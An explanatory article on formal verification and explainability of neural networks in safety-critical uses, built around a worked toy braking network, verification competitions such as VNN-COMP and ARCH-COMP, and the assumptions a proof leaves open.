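# Provable and explainable AI: what proofs and explanations can each establish about safety-critical decisions

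## Two questions about an AI decision: will it be safe, and why was it made?

Provable AI and explainable AI are two lines of research into evidence that could justify letting a machine-learned system make a decision. Researchers in provable AI try to prove mathematically that a system has a stated property, for instance that an aircraft's collision-avoidance controller never reports a clear path while another aircraft is approaching head-on. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to explain why a system produced a particular output, or how it works in general. Both kinds of evidence matter most for safety-critical decisions, where an error can injure or kill someone, such as those involved in braking a car, steering an aircraft or reading a medical scan.

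### A small network that brakes a car

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor, into output numbers. It multiplies the inputs by constants, adds up the results and passes the sums through simple non-linear functions, usually over several layers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines a network as a graph in which each node performs one such operation. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the constants by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs fit the examples well, which is why *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes networks as programs that emerge from data.

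The braking network is an invented example, small enough to check with a pencil. It has three inputs, each running from 0 to 1:

- s, the closing speed: 0 if the gap to the obstacle is not shrinking, 1 at the fastest rate the sensor can register;
- p, the proximity: 0 for an obstacle at the edge of the sensor's range, 1 for one right in front of the bumper;
- w, the wetness of the road: 0 for dry, 1 for soaked.

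From these it computes a score f, and the car brakes when f is above 0:

f = ReLU(s + p − 1) − ReLU(s − p) + 0.1w − 0.1

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The term ReLU(s + p − 1) is positive only when speed and proximity add up to more than 1, and it counts towards braking. ReLU(s − p) counts against braking when the car is closing fast on something still fairly distant. A wet road adds at most 0.1, and the constant −0.1 keeps the brakes off when the other terms are zero.

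Suppose the car is closing fast on a near obstacle on a damp road: s = 0.9, p = 0.8, w = 0.5. Then

f = ReLU(0.7) − ReLU(0.1) + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.55

and the car brakes.

A patient reader can see what this function does because it has only two ReLUs and a handful of constants. That quickly stops being true as networks grow. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a Brussels centre on regulation, notes that a network's raw constants mean nothing to a reader, even in very basic examples. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing, in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), compares a deep network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that a person would be unlikely to write.

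### What testing leaves out

The obvious way to check whether the network is safe is to test it. Suppose an engineer wants the car to brake whenever the closing speed is at least 0.9 and the obstacle is past the halfway mark (p above 0.5). The engineer tests every combination of inputs in steps of 0.1. The requirement applies to 110 of these combinations, and the network brakes in all of them.

When s = 0.95, p = 0.53 and the road is dry, the score is 0.48 − 0.42 − 0.1 = −0.04, so the car does not brake. The failures lie in a thin band between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, where the engineer ran no tests. A finer grid would have caught them but could still have missed a thinner band elsewhere.

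Edsger Dijkstra said of ordinary programs in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that testing is a good way to show that bugs are present, but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". This is slightly overstated because, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, if a function has finitely many possible inputs, trying every one proves it correct. Three inputs in steps of a thousandth give about a billion cases, which a computer can manage. But a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 images to try.

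The unexamined cases can also cause harm in practice. Cordeiro and colleagues credit Christian Szegedy's team with discovering that accurate image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels by an amount too small to see. Wing cites a classifier that no longer recognised a stop sign after researchers added graffiti to the sign, and another that labelled a benign skin lesion malignant after researchers added noise to the picture.

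### Does it always brake?

"Does it always brake when the obstacle is near and closing fast?" is a question about all inputs of a certain kind. It has a true or false answer, but only once somebody has fixed what "near" and "fast" mean. A specification does this. It is a precise statement of what must hold: for all inputs of this kind, the output is of that kind. One specification for the braking network would be:

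for all s, p and w from 0 to 1, if s ≥ 0.8 and p ≥ 0.8, then f > 0.

Cordeiro and colleagues write the general form as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P is a condition on the inputs and Q a condition on the outputs. A single input that satisfies P but leads to an output violating Q is a counterexample, and it shows that the specification is false. The dry-road case above is a counterexample to the engineer's requirement, but it has no bearing on the specification just given because its p of 0.53 is below 0.8.

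A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a given model meets a given specification under stated assumptions. Logicians write M ⊨ P for "the model M satisfies the property P", where P includes any condition on the inputs. Wing adds a term E for the surroundings, writing E, M ⊨ P, to make the proof's assumptions about them explicit. If M is a whole self-driving car, E has to describe traffic, roads and pedestrians. If M is only the braking network, the proof starts from the three numbers the network receives and doesn't show that the sensors measured them correctly.

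A specification for a neural network is nearly always partial. When Alan Turing proved a program correct in 1949, the program computed factorials, and mathematics already had a definition of the factorial to compare it with. Albarghouthi points out that no such definition exists for recognising a cat, and that people turn to machine learning for exactly the tasks they cannot define. What they can do is pick out properties that any acceptable network should have. The most studied is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input make only small changes to the output. In symbols, f is robust around an input x̂ if

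for all x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

where the double bars measure distance and ε and δ are small constants chosen in advance. Other properties come from the job itself, like the rule about the approaching aircraft, which engineers wrote for a real family of collision-avoidance networks. All of them relate inputs to outputs. A proof that the braking network meets its specification need not tell a passenger anything about why the car has just stopped.

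### Why did it brake just now?

This question concerns one case, and the person asking wants reasons they can use. XAI researchers use "explanation" to mean an account, meant for a person, of why a model gave an output or how it works. For the decision computed above, a reasonable explanation might be "The obstacle was close and the car was approaching it fast." *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) distinguishes local explanations from global ones. This explanation is local because it concerns one input and its output. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, as the remarks on each term of the braking formula did.

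Explanations also differ in where they come from. A separate method computes a post-hoc explanation after the model has been trained, for example by assigning each input a number for its contribution to the output. An intrinsic explanation is supposed to be part of the model's own computation. If the car ran on three readable rules instead of a network, the rule that fired would be the explanation. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody has checked it, and that intrinsic explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones.

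Those tests should measure faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, and plausible if it convinces a person. Suppose the car in the example displays the message "I braked because the road was wet." This is plausible on a rainy day, but it is false, because setting w to 0 only lowers the score from 0.55 to 0.50 and the car still brakes. Displaying the arithmetic instead would be completely faithful but would convince hardly anyone.

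Jacovi and Goldberg think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the most dangerous kind. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. People can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers can change an input to the braking network and recompute its output, but for large language models they have to use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of these tests can vary by task and model, so measuring faithfulness is still an open problem.

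### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People often say that both proofs and explanations "build trust", but trust is different from reliance and trustworthiness. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) follows the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is an act, such as following the system's advice or leaving the job to it. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trustworthiness as the property of a system that justifies trusting it. Trustworthiness also depends on the task. For example, a braking system might be trustworthy on a motorway but not in a crowded car park.

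Trust and reliance can easily exist without each other. A passenger who is frightened of the braking network but has no other way to get to work relies on it without trusting it. A driver may praise the system and still keep a foot over the pedal. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others, yet were equally likely to rely on all of them.

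Scharowski and colleagues suspect that this confusion is one reason the evidence on transparency and trust looks so mixed. In one study they discuss, explanations of whether a hotel review was genuine raised "trust", which the experimenters defined as the share of cases in which people went along with the machine. In another, on university admissions, the experimenters measured trust with a questionnaire and found that explanations made no difference. The two results don't conflict, because the first study measured behaviour and the second measured an attitude.

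*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports that philosophers commonly hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". Some doubt that trust can apply to a machine at all, but that dispute matters less for a brake. The same paper suggests that a developer who regards a system purely as a tool would do better to concentrate on its reliability. For safety, the aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Increasing trust leads to appropriate reliance only if the trust rises and falls with how good the system actually is.

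### Who is asking

The engineer who built the braking network wants to know what to fix. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, found that developers seek explanations mainly for quality assurance, to help them test and debug. A counterexample helps them do both. The certifier, who has to approve the car before anyone sells it, needs evidence about the whole range of conditions in which people will drive it, so the reasons behind a single stop are of little use. Regulators and auditors may also ask for explanations, but as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes, they do so to establish compliance with legal and ethical standards, often with rigorous documentation.

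The operator, here the driver, has perhaps a second to decide whether to override. According to CERRE, whether an explanation of a single output is needed, and what form it should take, depends on factors including the time available, the user's expertise and the stakes. Any explanation short enough for the driver will omit something the engineer would want.

Someone hit by a car that failed to brake wants to know why it failed in their case, and needs an answer solid enough to support a challenge. CERRE calls this purpose contestability. A proof that the network met its specification may be of little comfort to them, though it could show that the fault lay elsewhere, in a sensor or in the specification itself. CERRE found that, as of 2023, most XAI research had concentrated on the needs of data scientists.

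### Where the two traditions come from

The proof tradition is much older than modern neural networks. In his 1949 paper, *Checking a Large Routine*, Turing split a factorial program into single instructions, proved a small result about each and joined the results into a proof of the whole. A year earlier he had described "unorganized machines", a simple forerunner of neural networks, so Albarghouthi traces both subjects to him. In the late 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed this style of reasoning into a general logic of programs. In the early 1980s researchers in the United States and France invented model checking, in which a computer explores every state a system can reach. Hardware makers had a commercial reason to take an interest, particularly after 1994, when Intel's Pentium processor turned out to make errors in division. Wing lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among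 the companies that use formal verification. Researchers extended it to neural networks only recently. Guy Katz and colleagues published their pioneering work on the aircraft networks in 2017, and researchers have held an annual competition between verification programs since 2020.

Explanation became a concern in AI with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules to specialist problems. MYCIN, a research system for diagnosing blood infections, could show which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Such records were easy to produce because the rules were already in symbols that people could read, but making them useful was harder. Preece and colleagues recount that developers often struggled to interpret the records, and that doctors and other specialists did not recognise the reasoning as anything like their own. Better methods of explanation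 arrived only when the boom in expert systems was nearly over.

Deep learning brought the problem back in a worse form, because the activity of artificial neurons contains no readable rules to print out. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, list the questions they wanted a user to be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" A computer can check each step of a proof, but they argued that to find out whether an explanation works, researchers have to run psychological experiments on the people who receive it.

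## How a neural network is proved to meet a specification

In a specification of the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove that a network f meets such a specification, usually by searching for a counterexample. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the network meets the specification.

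A verifier can therefore return three results: "proved", "violated" or "unknown". Anyone can check "violated" by running the network on the counterexample. "Proved" is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs, so confidence in it depends on the verifier's method. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, so even one that always returns "unknown" is sound. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "violated".

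The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition in neural network verification, distinguish exact methods, which are sound and complete, from over-approximative ones, which are sound but incomplete. Some tools are unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such entrant, SobolBox, which samples a network at many points and compares the range of outputs it finds with the specification. Its developer calls its "proved" verdict "high-confidence but unsound".

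### Three attempts at one proof

Here is a property of the braking network to prove:

for all s, p and w from 0 to 1, if s ≥ 0.6 and p ≥ 0.6, then f > 0.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with the range in which it must lie:

- s + p − 1 lies between 0.2 and 1, and so does ReLU(s + p − 1);
- s − p lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so ReLU(s − p) lies between 0 and 0.4;
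- 0.1w − 0.1 lies between −0.1 and 0.

Taking the worst end of each range gives f ≥ 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.3. This bound is correct, but it doesn't show whether the network ever fails to brake or the calculation is just too crude. Here the calculation is too crude, because it combines values that can't occur together. ReLU(s + p − 1) is as low as 0.2 only when s and p are both 0.6, while ReLU(s − p) reaches 0.4 only when s is 1 and p is 0.6. No input meets both conditions, but interval arithmetic treats the s in one term as unrelated to the s in the other.

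Linear relaxation keeps s and p as symbols and replaces each troublesome ReLU with straight lines that bound it. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

because the right-hand side is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For z = s − p, with l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, the line is 0.5(s − p) + 0.2. The other ReLU needs no such treatment, because its input is always positive and it simply equals s + p − 1. Putting both into the formula gives

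f ≥ (s + p − 1) − 0.5(s − p) − 0.2 + 0.1w − 0.1 = 0.5s + 1.5p + 0.1w − 1.3.

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.1, at s = p = 0.6 and w = 0. This is better than −0.3 but still not enough.

What works is to split the problem on whether s exceeds p:

- If s ≤ p, then ReLU(s − p) is 0 and f = s + p + 0.1w − 1.1, which is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.1 = 0.1.
- If s > p, then ReLU(s − p) is s − p. The two s terms cancel, leaving f = 2p + 0.1w − 1.1, which is at least 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1.

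Every input falls under one of these cases, so f is at least 0.1 and the car always brakes. The bound can't be improved, since f is exactly 0.1 when s = p = 0.6 on a dry road.

The formula for s > p also explains the thin band of failures described in the introduction, which the engineer's tests missed. At high speed on a dry road, the score is 2p − 1.1, so the car brakes only when p is above 0.55, not 0.5. A complete verifier run on the engineer's requirement would return a counterexample with p between 0.5 and 0.55.

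### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Verifiers do the same things on a larger scale. In bound propagation, the verifier works layer by layer, computing limits on each neuron from the limits on the neurons before it. Intervals take the least computation, but linear limits are tighter. Some tools use more elaborate shapes. For example, CORA and PyRAT enclose the possible outputs in zonotopes, which are like boxes with slanted sides, so they can represent two neurons rising and falling together.

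Linear relaxation also lets a verifier choose the lower line. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), so the verifier can use whichever slope gives the best final bound. α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good constants. The braking example had no slope to adjust, because ReLU(s − p) counts against braking and the bound therefore uses only the upper line.

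When the bounds don't settle a property, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. It splits the problem into parts, bounds each part separately, and splits again any part it hasn't proved. The proof above split on ReLU(s − p), which is inactive when s ≤ p and active when s > p. A verifier can also split the inputs. With the same linear relaxation, cutting the ranges of s and p in suitable places proves the braking property with four boxes of inputs, compared with two cases for the ReLU split. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks, which makes sense because an image has thousands of inputs.

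The 2026 competition gives some idea of how much splitting matters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples with a standard gradient search and then tries bound propagation without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, the best tool, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Simple methods were therefore enough to find most of the counterexamples but not to produce most of the proofs. α,β-CROWN has other refinements too, so splitting alone doesn't explain the difference.

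### Why the cost can explode

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n activity patterns. Within any one pattern the network is a linear function, which is easy to bound, but the number of patterns can make the proof difficult. The braking network has at most four patterns, and the precondition s, p ≥ 0.6 rules out two of them by keeping ReLU(s + p − 1) active. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

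In practice, verifiers skip nearly all of these patterns. They don't have to split on a ReLU whose input never changes sign, and one good bound can cover millions of patterns at once. But this isn't guaranteed to work every time, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). A fast general method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

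The reason is that a ReLU network can encode logic. Take the clause "a or b or not c", where each letter is 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 0 when the clause is false and 1 otherwise. With one such ReLU for each clause, and two more for each variable to exclude values between 0 and 1, a network can compute whether a whole formula is true. Asking whether any input makes the formula true is then a verification problem. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a competition benchmark in this way, using 50 formulas that some input satisfies and 50 that no input does. In 2025 three tools settled all 100 within the time limit. PyRAT found a satisfying input for every formula that had one, but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

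### ACAS Xu, the first serious test

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues tested their methods on the neural networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the constants set in training). Each network's five inputs describe the state of the two aircraft. Each of its five outputs is a score for one possible turn advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The rule about an aircraft approaching head-on therefore becomes a numerical requirement that, for all inputs in a certain range, the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

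Katz's team wrote ten such properties. The standard benchmark checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2025 the competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) presents the exercise as one step in a tutorial.

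### What different guarantees cover

The ACAS Xu proofs, like the braking proof, cover every input in a region that somebody described in advance. Where such a description is available, this is the strongest kind of guarantee about a network on its own. The cersyve benchmark includes properties of control systems that must hold over the whole bounded state space. Specifications can also compare two runs of a network. For example, the braking network satisfies "moving the obstacle closer never lowers the score", because raising p can only increase the ReLU that counts towards braking and decrease the one that counts against it. In 2026 the competition introduced a new version of its specification language, partly so that people could write such properties.

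Nobody can write a formula for the region "all pictures of a stop sign", so for images researchers settle for proving local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the decision. In the encounter from the introduction, with s = 0.9, p = 0.8 and w = 0.5, the car still brakes if each reading changes by up to 0.26, because the score falls from 0.55 to about 0.004 at worst. The proof covers quite a large box of encounters around that point, but it doesn't cover the failure at s = 0.95 and p = 0.53 on a dry road.

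To assess a whole image classifier, researchers repeat the local proof for thousands of test images and report certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and on which a verifier has proved it robust. Konstantin Kaulen did this for six networks trained to be robust, giving the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. One network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A wider version classified more images correctly (85.4%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.3%), and the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. The wider network may therefore be robust on some of the images that the verifier did not certify. Ladner and colleagues include Kaulen's warning that verification time is becoming "a major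 computational bottleneck" for robust training.

### Guarantees with a probability attached

When a network is too large for an exact proof, a probabilistic guarantee may still be possible. Its value depends on what the probability ranges over.

Randomized smoothing changes the system before proving anything about it. The car runs the network many times on the same readings, adding random noise each time, and follows the decision that comes up most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the majority decision with probability at least q, where q is above one half. Then the majority decision stays the same for any change to the readings smaller than

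σ × Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its ordinary straight-line distance.

Nobody can compute q exactly for a large network, so an engineer estimates it by sampling. Suppose the noise has σ = 0.05 and the network brakes in all of 1,000 noisy runs around the example encounter. If q were below 0.993, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. The engineer can therefore state, with 99.9% confidence, that the decision is safe against any change of up to 0.05 × 2.46, or about 0.12. The 0.1% is the chance that the noise samples were misleading, not the chance of a crash, and it doesn't depend on how often particular road conditions occur. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote over many noisy runs, not to a car that runs the network just once.

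Conformal prediction uses past cases to put error bars on future ones, and it can treat the network as a black box. Suppose a camera estimates the proximity p, and the engineer has recorded 99 encounters in which the true value is known. The engineer ranks the 99 errors by size and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.04. If the next encounter arises in the same way as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is at most 0.04 is at least 95%.

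The 95% probability is an average over the recorded encounters and the new one together, so it may not hold on foggy mornings, when all the large errors could occur. The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change, for instance when the manufacturer starts selling the car in a snowier country.

Researchers can use the same idea in verification by drawing inputs at random from the region that a specification covers. This method can miss failures, as the engineer's requirement in the introduction shows. If all inputs with s ≥ 0.9 and p > 0.5 are equally likely, the braking network meets the requirement for exactly 95% of them. A guarantee at the 95% level would be correct even though the network fails in a band of inputs. A random draw would seldom land in that band, but a fast approach on a dry road passes through it.

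### A controller in a loop with the physical world

All of these guarantees concern single decisions. A passenger cares whether the car stops in time, which depends on a long series of decisions and on what the car and the obstacle do in between. To prove that the car will stop in time, researchers need equations for the physical system as well as the network. They start with a set of possible states and compute a set that contains every command the network could give. Then they compute a set that contains every state those commands could lead to a fraction of a second later, and repeat. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe, as long as the equations are right.

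ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition without rankings, tests tools on such problems. In 2026 its organisers ran four tools on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is a cruise controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons that issues a command every tenth of a second. The tool has to prove that when the car in front suddenly slows down, the distance between the cars stays above a safe minimum for the next five seconds, for a range of starting positions and speeds. CORA, one of the four tools, proved this in about three seconds. Across all the benchmarks, it attempted 23 problems, proving that the specification held in 14 and finding violations in 7. In one of the 14, balancing a pole on a moving cart, it succeeded only after the researchers shrank the set of starting states.

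CORA reached no answer on the two remaining problems. In one, a spacecraft approaches another to dock. The simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosure adds a little slack at every step, and over the 40 seconds it grew too large to be useful. How engineers train a controller also affects how long verification takes. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot-navigation network trained in the usual way, and 2.3 seconds for a network of the same size trained for robustness.

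Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots to climb or descend. In the test scenario, another aircraft is about 130 feet below the pilot's, which is already descending, and the vertical distance between them must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. Assuming that the pilot responds to each advisory with medium acceleration, CORA proved the system safe for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second. If the pilot instead responds in the least helpful way the advisory permits, the proof for the same networks holds only at 19.5 feet per second.

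CORA also found violations at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, but the networks did not necessarily cause them. Under the benchmark's equations, a pilot descending at 28.5 feet per second still comes within 100 feet after two seconds, even when pulling up at once with the strongest acceleration the benchmark allows.

### What the tools can do now

In VNN-COMP, tools verify networks on their own. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for running out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the scores so that every benchmark counts equally. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the extended track contains the rest.

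| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks (regular / extended) | 16 / 9 | 24 / 6 |
| Problems in the regular track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Settled by the winner, α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |

α,β-CROWN has dominated the competition for years. In 2024 Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported its team's fourth consecutive win, so 2026 was the sixth. The runner-up in 2026 was more of a surprise. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 problems. It does not appear in the organisers' list of tools that gave incorrect answers.

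The 95% for 2025 slightly overstates what the field can do. Two-fifths of the problems came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. It settled 64.5% on a benchmark of photographs in 100 categories, with networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 62.5% on small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same design as language models. Those last two benchmarks excluded properties that a simple method could prove, which lowered both percentages.

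Wrong answers are more worrying, since a proof is unreliable if the program that produced it has a bug. SoundnessBench tests for such bugs with 50 false properties of networks that its designers trained to contain hidden counterexamples. In 2025 α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found a counterexample to every property. CORA wrongly reported 18 of the properties as proved, and NeuralSAT 12.

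The tools nevertheless earned points for these verdicts in the main ranking. Because computers round their arithmetic, the same counterexample can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so the organisers published a second ranking that tolerates differences of up to a millionth. The tools lost points for the false proofs only in this second ranking. On the photographs in 100 categories, a tool called NNV came first in the main ranking, with 190 of 200 properties reported as proved, and last in the second, where 19 of its verdicts counted as wrong. These errors may come from a conformal method that NNV's developers had added for larger networks, which they note gives only probabilistic guarantees.

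The organisers tightened the rules for 2026, so that a counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and a counterexample whose output passes only with some tolerance can't overturn another tool's proof. Even so, Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, though the count includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new entrant, had 955, and its developer attributes many of them to a last-minute bug.

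One remedy would be for verifiers to write out their proofs in full, so that a much smaller program could check every step and nobody would have to trust the verifier itself. Running the network already provides this kind of check for counterexamples. NeuralSAT's developers are among those working on such proofs, and the competition's organisers hope eventually to require them from every entrant. The proofs would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, most of whose code was written by an AI system.

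### From 13,000 parameters to a trillion

The largest network in either competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for this network, though some allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their designers had shrunk them because a transformer's attention mechanism multiplies computed quantities together and is harder to bound than a ReLU.

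No tool in these competitions proved anything about a network remotely like a modern language model. Leading AI companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their language models, but some developers of open models do. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16, 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer and 77 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, since the number of inputs that can vary and the number of unstable ReLUs matter more.

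The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to language. One of its two networks has to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other handles medical queries. The designers took a sentence, generated many rewordings of it, and used a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each rewording into a list of numbers, which they represented as a point in 30 dimensions. They then drew the smallest box around all the points. The verifier has to prove that a small network, with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, classifies every point in the box correctly, but it doesn't check Sentence-BERT itself. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any actual sentence. A proof also doesn't cover every possible rewording, because one that the designers didn't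 generate could fall outside the box.

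## What a proof leaves open

The braking network provably brakes whenever s and p are both at least 0.6. To conclude from this that the car is safe, a passenger has to assume several other things:

- the sensor readings match what is on the road;
- the precondition covers the situations the car will meet;
- braking when the specification requires it is enough to prevent a collision;
- the chip in the car computes the same function that the engineers verified;
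- the verifier made no mistake.

All but the last can be false while the theorem remains true.

### A true theorem and a crash

Suppose fog makes the sensor report p = 0.4 when the true value is 0.8, with s = 0.9 and w = 0.5. Then

f = ReLU(0.3) − ReLU(0.5) + 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.25

and the car does not brake. With the correct reading the score would have been 0.55. The theorem still holds, because it concerns readings of at least 0.6 and the network received 0.4.

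An engineer can extend the theorem to cover sensor error. If both readings are at least a, for any a above 0.5, the lowest possible score is 2a − 1.1, which is positive when a exceeds 0.55. So the car brakes whenever the true speed and proximity are both at least 0.6, provided that each reading is off by less than 0.05. If the true values are both at least 0.8, each reading can be off by any amount below 0.25. This theorem is more useful because it covers the true speed and proximity rather than just the readings, and a test team can measure the sensor errors in fog. In this example they would find an error of 0.4, which is too large for either version.

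A second sensor would make missed obstacles rarer. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both miss it only once in a million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a standard calculation in safety engineering. But snow on the front of the car could block both sensors at once, which would make one in a million far too low an estimate.

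The precondition requires s to be at least 0.6, so the theorem doesn't cover slow approaches. On a dry road the network never brakes when s is 0.1 or less, even with an obstacle at the bumper, because s + p − 1 can't exceed 0.1 and the constant cancels it. If s = 1 stands for 25 metres per second, s = 0.1 is 9 km/h. A car moving through a car park at that speed would hit a child without braking, and the theorem would still be true.

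Braking also doesn't guarantee that the car stops in time. Suppose the sensor has a range of 100 metres, so that p = 0.5 means 50 metres away. At top speed on a soaked road the score is 2p − 1, and the brakes come on at 50 metres. If the tyres grip well enough to slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 25²/(2 × 5) = 62.5 metres to stop from its top speed of 25 metres per second. It therefore hits a stationary obstacle at about 40 km/h, even though it braked exactly as the specification requires. A proof about the whole loop of car, road and network, like those in ARCH-COMP, would have exposed the problem, but it would depend on the figure for grip, which is lower on ice.

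The proof also treats every number as exact, but a chip rounds them. A chip that stored only multiples of 0.25 would round s = p = 0.6 to 0.5 and the constant 0.1 to 0, giving a score of 0 and no braking. Real chips are much more precise, but manufacturers often compress networks by storing their constants with fewer digits, and a proof about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the compressed one. A faulty verifier, like those behind the false proofs in the 2025 competition, is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, since a small proof-checking program would catch its mistakes.

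### Why pedestrians are harder to specify than distances

"Keep at least two metres from every obstacle" is easy to turn into a formula because distance can be calculated from positions. "Recognise every pedestrian" is much harder because, as Albarghouthi said of cats, nobody has a definition to compare the network with. The precondition would have to be a statement about pixels that is true of every picture containing a pedestrian and no others. It would have to include a wheelchair user, a child half hidden by a parked van and someone in a dinosaur costume, but exclude a picture of a footballer on the side of a bus.

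Proofs of local robustness don't fill the gap, because most pictures of pedestrians are not almost identical to any that people have labelled.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by specifying the effect they want. The rule "Don't hit anything taller than 20 centimetres" protects pedestrians without mentioning them. But it treats a child at the kerb the same as a lamp post, while a good driver slows down only for the child, who may step out.

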